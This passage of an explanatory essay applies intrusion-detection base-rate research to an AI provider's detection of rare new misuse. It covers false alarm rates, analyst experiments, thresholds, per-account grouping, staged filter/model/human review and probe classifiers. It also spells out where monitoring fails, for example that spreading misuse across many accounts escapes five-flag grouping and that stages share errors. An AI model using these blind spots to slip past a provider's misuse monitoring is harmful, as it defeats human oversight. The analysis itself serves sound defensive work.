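Axelsson applied this to a small network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With a perfect detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is about two-thirds. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces precision to 58%, while keeping detection perfect but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces precision to 2%. Several of the detectors that researchers had tested by then had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this network.

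The new use in the running example is 20 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the new use's requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. Each day it would raise 900 correct alarms and about a million false ones, for a precision of 0.09%. A perfect detection rate would add only 100 correct alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million requests.

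The detector is still useful, because a flagged request is about 900 times as likely as a random one to belong to the new use. But a person would have to read about 1,100 alarms to find one such request.

### What fills a real alert queue

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's nine security staff faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

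At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also blamed benign triggers for most of their false alarms. For an AI provider, harmless new topics would be benign triggers, and a more accurate novelty detector would still flag them.

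### An experiment with security analysts

Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false, but had to rely on studies of power stations, factories and ships. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how the false alarm rate affects security work. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, security courses and the university's IT security office.

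The volunteers played junior analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. They could escalate or dismiss each alarm, using a guide to travel times and risky locations. For one group 25 of the alarms were real, and for the other only seven. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right. The researchers discarded data from one person who failed an attention check.

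| Average per participant | Half of alarms false (25 people) | 86% of alarms false (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 42% |
| All decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in real alarms escalated was not.

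The difference in base rates, rather than worse judgement, explains most of the drop in precision. The averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms as well as its own, it would have escalated five or six real ones and 12 false ones, for a precision of about 31%, close to the second group's median of 33%.

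The slowdown is harder to explain away. The second group took 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6 for the first, so it would get through about a quarter fewer alarms in a fixed working day.

The experiment can't settle whether false alarms make people miss real ones. The second group's average detection rate was nine points lower, but that group had only seven real alarms. A session of under an hour can't reproduce months of fatigue. Real alarms were also much more common than in the running example, at one in seven rather than one in 1,100. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment on malicious email in which detection got worse only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

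Evidence from workplaces is less controlled, but it suggests that false alarms do harm. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid, and others in which frequent false alarms slowed the response to real events. It also cites a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden, Layman and colleagues take the contrary view, based partly on personal experience, that analysts get used to false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. That might help with the alerts analysts open, but not with the ones they can't get to.

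### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to require a higher score for an alarm. Suppose the detector's scores for ordinary requests and for the new use follow two equally wide bell curves, spaced so that one threshold gives the 90% and 0.1% rates given earlier. The table shows the results at stricter thresholds. The last column assumes that staff review 1,000 randomly chosen alarms a day, or all of them if there are fewer.

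| False alarm rate per request | New-use requests flagged | False alarms per day | Precision | New-use requests found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 743 | 100,000 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 543 | 10,000 | 5% | 52 |
| 1 in a million | 351 | 1,000 | 26% | 260 |
| 1 in 10 million | 204 | 100 | 67% | 204 |

The strictest detector misses 80% of the requests, but reviewers find about 200 times as many with it as with the loosest. Reviewers need only a few examples to find a new use, and another 1,000 requests from that use arrive the next day. Missing most of the requests matters much more if a single one can do serious harm.

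The lower rows are optimistic because real scores have longer tails. The whole table also assumes that the detector happens to give high scores to a use nobody has described.

### Alarming on accounts or clusters

One attack can set off many alerts. Yang and colleagues reconstruct a 2021 case in which an intruder used a hijacked server to try passwords on other machines and set off more than 1,000 alerts. Treating those alerts as one alarm saves a lot of reading.

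Suppose the billion daily requests come from ten million accounts that send 100 each, and the provider raises an alarm only when an account gets five flags in a day. If 0.1% of ordinary requests are flagged by mistake, fewer than one ordinary account a day would reach five flags on average, compared with a million false alarms a day if every flag raised one. The 20 accounts from the extraction example, with 50 new-use requests each, would get about 45 flags each, so the provider would still catch all of them.

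This works so well only because the false flags in the example fall on accounts at random. In practice, some customers' ordinary work resembles misuse. If 1,000 accounts belong to security researchers and the detector flags 10% of their requests, nearly all of these accounts will reach five flags, and precision falls to about 2%. Requiring five flags per account can also miss every case of the new use. If 1,000 people each make one request for it, almost certainly none of their accounts will reach five flags. Grouping by cluster could still find these people if their requests fall in the same cluster.

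Tests on security alerts support grouping related alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by a combination of five signals, including the number of alerts and the number of different kinds of alert on the same machine at about the same time. On average over eight datasets, a randomly chosen attack alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when they ranked by severity alone. Ranking rare kinds of alert first did slightly worse than chance, because attacks often produced many alerts of the same kind. Yang and colleagues, however, saw some promise in rare patterns at their centre. Real attacks caused between 1% and 98% of the alerts in the eight datasets, so these results are weak evidence about a target as rare as one in a million.

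### A filter, a model and a person

A provider can also examine requests in stages. A filter that takes little compute checks every request, a stronger model checks those the filter flags, and a person reviews those the model passes on. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes combining automated classifiers with human review for known kinds of harmful material.

Suppose each stage recognises 90% of the new-use requests it receives. The filter wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, and the model and the person each wrongly pass 1%. If the stages make their errors independently, the odds that a request belongs to the new use rise at each stage by a factor of d/f:

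(1 / 1,000,000) × 900 × 90 × 90 ≈ 7.3.

Odds of 7.3 to 1 mean a precision of 88%. Independence means that an ordinary request wrongly flagged by the filter is no more likely than any other ordinary request to be wrongly flagged by the model. That is rarely true, because a security student's homework or a crime novel can look suspicious at every stage. The last column of the table assumes that the model wrongly flags 20% of the filter's false alarms and that the reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of those.

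| After this stage | New-use requests left | Ordinary requests left, independent errors | Ordinary requests left, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model | 810 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Person | 729 | 100 | 20,000 |

With shared errors, the final precision is 3.5%. At five minutes per review, the provider would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers, compared with about 110 if the errors were independent. Because an error rate measured on ordinary traffic can be far too low, the provider has to measure each stage on the requests that the previous stage passes to it.

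Overlap reduces misses, however. If the stages all recognised exactly the same requests, 900 would pass all three instead of 729. But requests from one use also resemble each other, so an average detection rate of 73% could mean that the system finds 73% of the requests from every use, or that it finds every request from 73% of uses and none from the rest. In the second case, waiting for more requests from a missed use does not help.

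Running detectors side by side and accepting an alarm from any of them reduces misses, though again by less than if their errors were independent. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, five procedures for investigating security alerts. All five procedures missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts.

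### Language models as the middle stage

Language models have done well at this job, but only in small tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 52 of 55 real alerts and dismissed all 80 false ones. Dismissing all 80 is still compatible with an error rate as high as 3.7% on false alerts, which would leave 37,000 of the filter's million false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues set a harder test, in which the model had to search a company's logs for evidence about each of 1,247 alerts. The best of the five procedures still dismissed 40% of the attack alerts, often after its searches found nothing. They then designed a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system also has stricter requirements for dismissing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

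A simple program would have done well on that test too, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only those alerts would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. But the new system also did well on a second set of 337 alerts with different attacks. It cost about $0.11 per alert, or $109,000 a day for the filter's million alarms.

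In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how a model affects the detection of whole attacks rather than single alerts. In a simulation of a large company's systems, earlier stages reduced 422,509 events a day to 85 alerts. Language models then removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. To prevent this, Canale added a fixed rule that sends the riskiest alerts straight to people and lets the model close others only when it is very confident. With this rule and cleaner alerts from the earlier stages, the model left at least one alert for every detected attack in three simulations, but in three new ones it removed every alert for four detected attacks.

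The first stage can be very cheap to run on AI traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a request. When a separate language model was consulted only if the probe was unsure, the error was lower than when that model checked everything, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The probes and models that did best on ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of them, so the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the running example is not pessimistic.

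### Choosing a threshold

Let R be the cost of one review and M the harm that a review prevents if it finds a request from the new use. If an alarm has probability p of being correct, reviewing it is worthwhile when pM > R, or

p > R / M.

With R at $5 and M at $10,000, an alarm is worth reviewing if its chance of being correct is above one in 2,000. When a provider considers lowering the threshold, this test applies to the extra alarms that would be added, not to the average over all alarms. In the bell-curve table, moving from a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 200 correct alarms and 90,000 false ones. About one in 450 of the added alarms is correct, so the step is worthwhile. The next step adds 157 correct alarms and 900,000 false ones, or one correct in 5,700, which is too few to justify the reviews. A provider that looked only at the average precision after that step,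 one in 1,100, would wrongly take it.

Under the formula, staff would review about 100,000 alarms a day at a cost of $500,000. If they can review only 1,000 a day, the provider should set the threshold to give 1,000 alarms, about 320 of them correct. The next alarm in the ranking would still have about a 10% chance of being correct, so another $5 review would prevent about $1,000 of harm on average. That is a reason to hire more reviewers, but until they arrive, lowering the threshold would only add to the alarms waiting for review.

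Further reviews also help much less once staff have recognised a new use, because they can write a filter for the remaining requests. A provider that wants to find several new uses should therefore spread its reviews over different suspicious groups.

Weights on error rates can hide assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. But when only one request in a million is a target, those weights treat one missed request as being as bad as 100,000 false alarms.

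### Many alarms or few

The case for accepting many false alarms is strongest when a miss could be catastrophic. If M is $100 million, a review is worthwhile at a probability of one in 20 million, so even a randomly chosen request would qualify. The argument is sound for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, particularly if software can respond without waiting for a person, for example by consulting a stronger model or refusing to answer. But refusing every flagged request in the running example would turn away a million legitimate requests a day.

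Some people want few alarms because reviewers have limited time. In Canale's simulation, analysts could tolerate only ten false alarms a day, and the share of attacks found fell from 62% to 32% when there were ten times as many users and events. Yang and colleagues note that alerts preceded the data breach at the retailer Target, but staff missed them. But *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the signals makes a detection system useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal.

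There is better evidence that too many alarms overload reviewers than that they worsen reviewers' judgement. Layman and Roden found slower work but no clear loss of accuracy, whereas an alarm that nobody has time to open is a miss. The potential for serious harm is therefore a good reason to pay for more reviewers or better automatic stages, but not to send ten people enough alarms to occupy 1,000.

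A provider can keep a low threshold and a short queue by storing the weaker flags, counting them by account and cluster, and showing staff only the highest-ranked groups. Staff can also check a random sample of the rest, but this can easily miss a rare use. If they find nothing in 299 randomly chosen flags, up to 1% of the unread flags could still be correct. Among a million flags, that would be 10,000 requests, ten times as many as the new use makes in a day.
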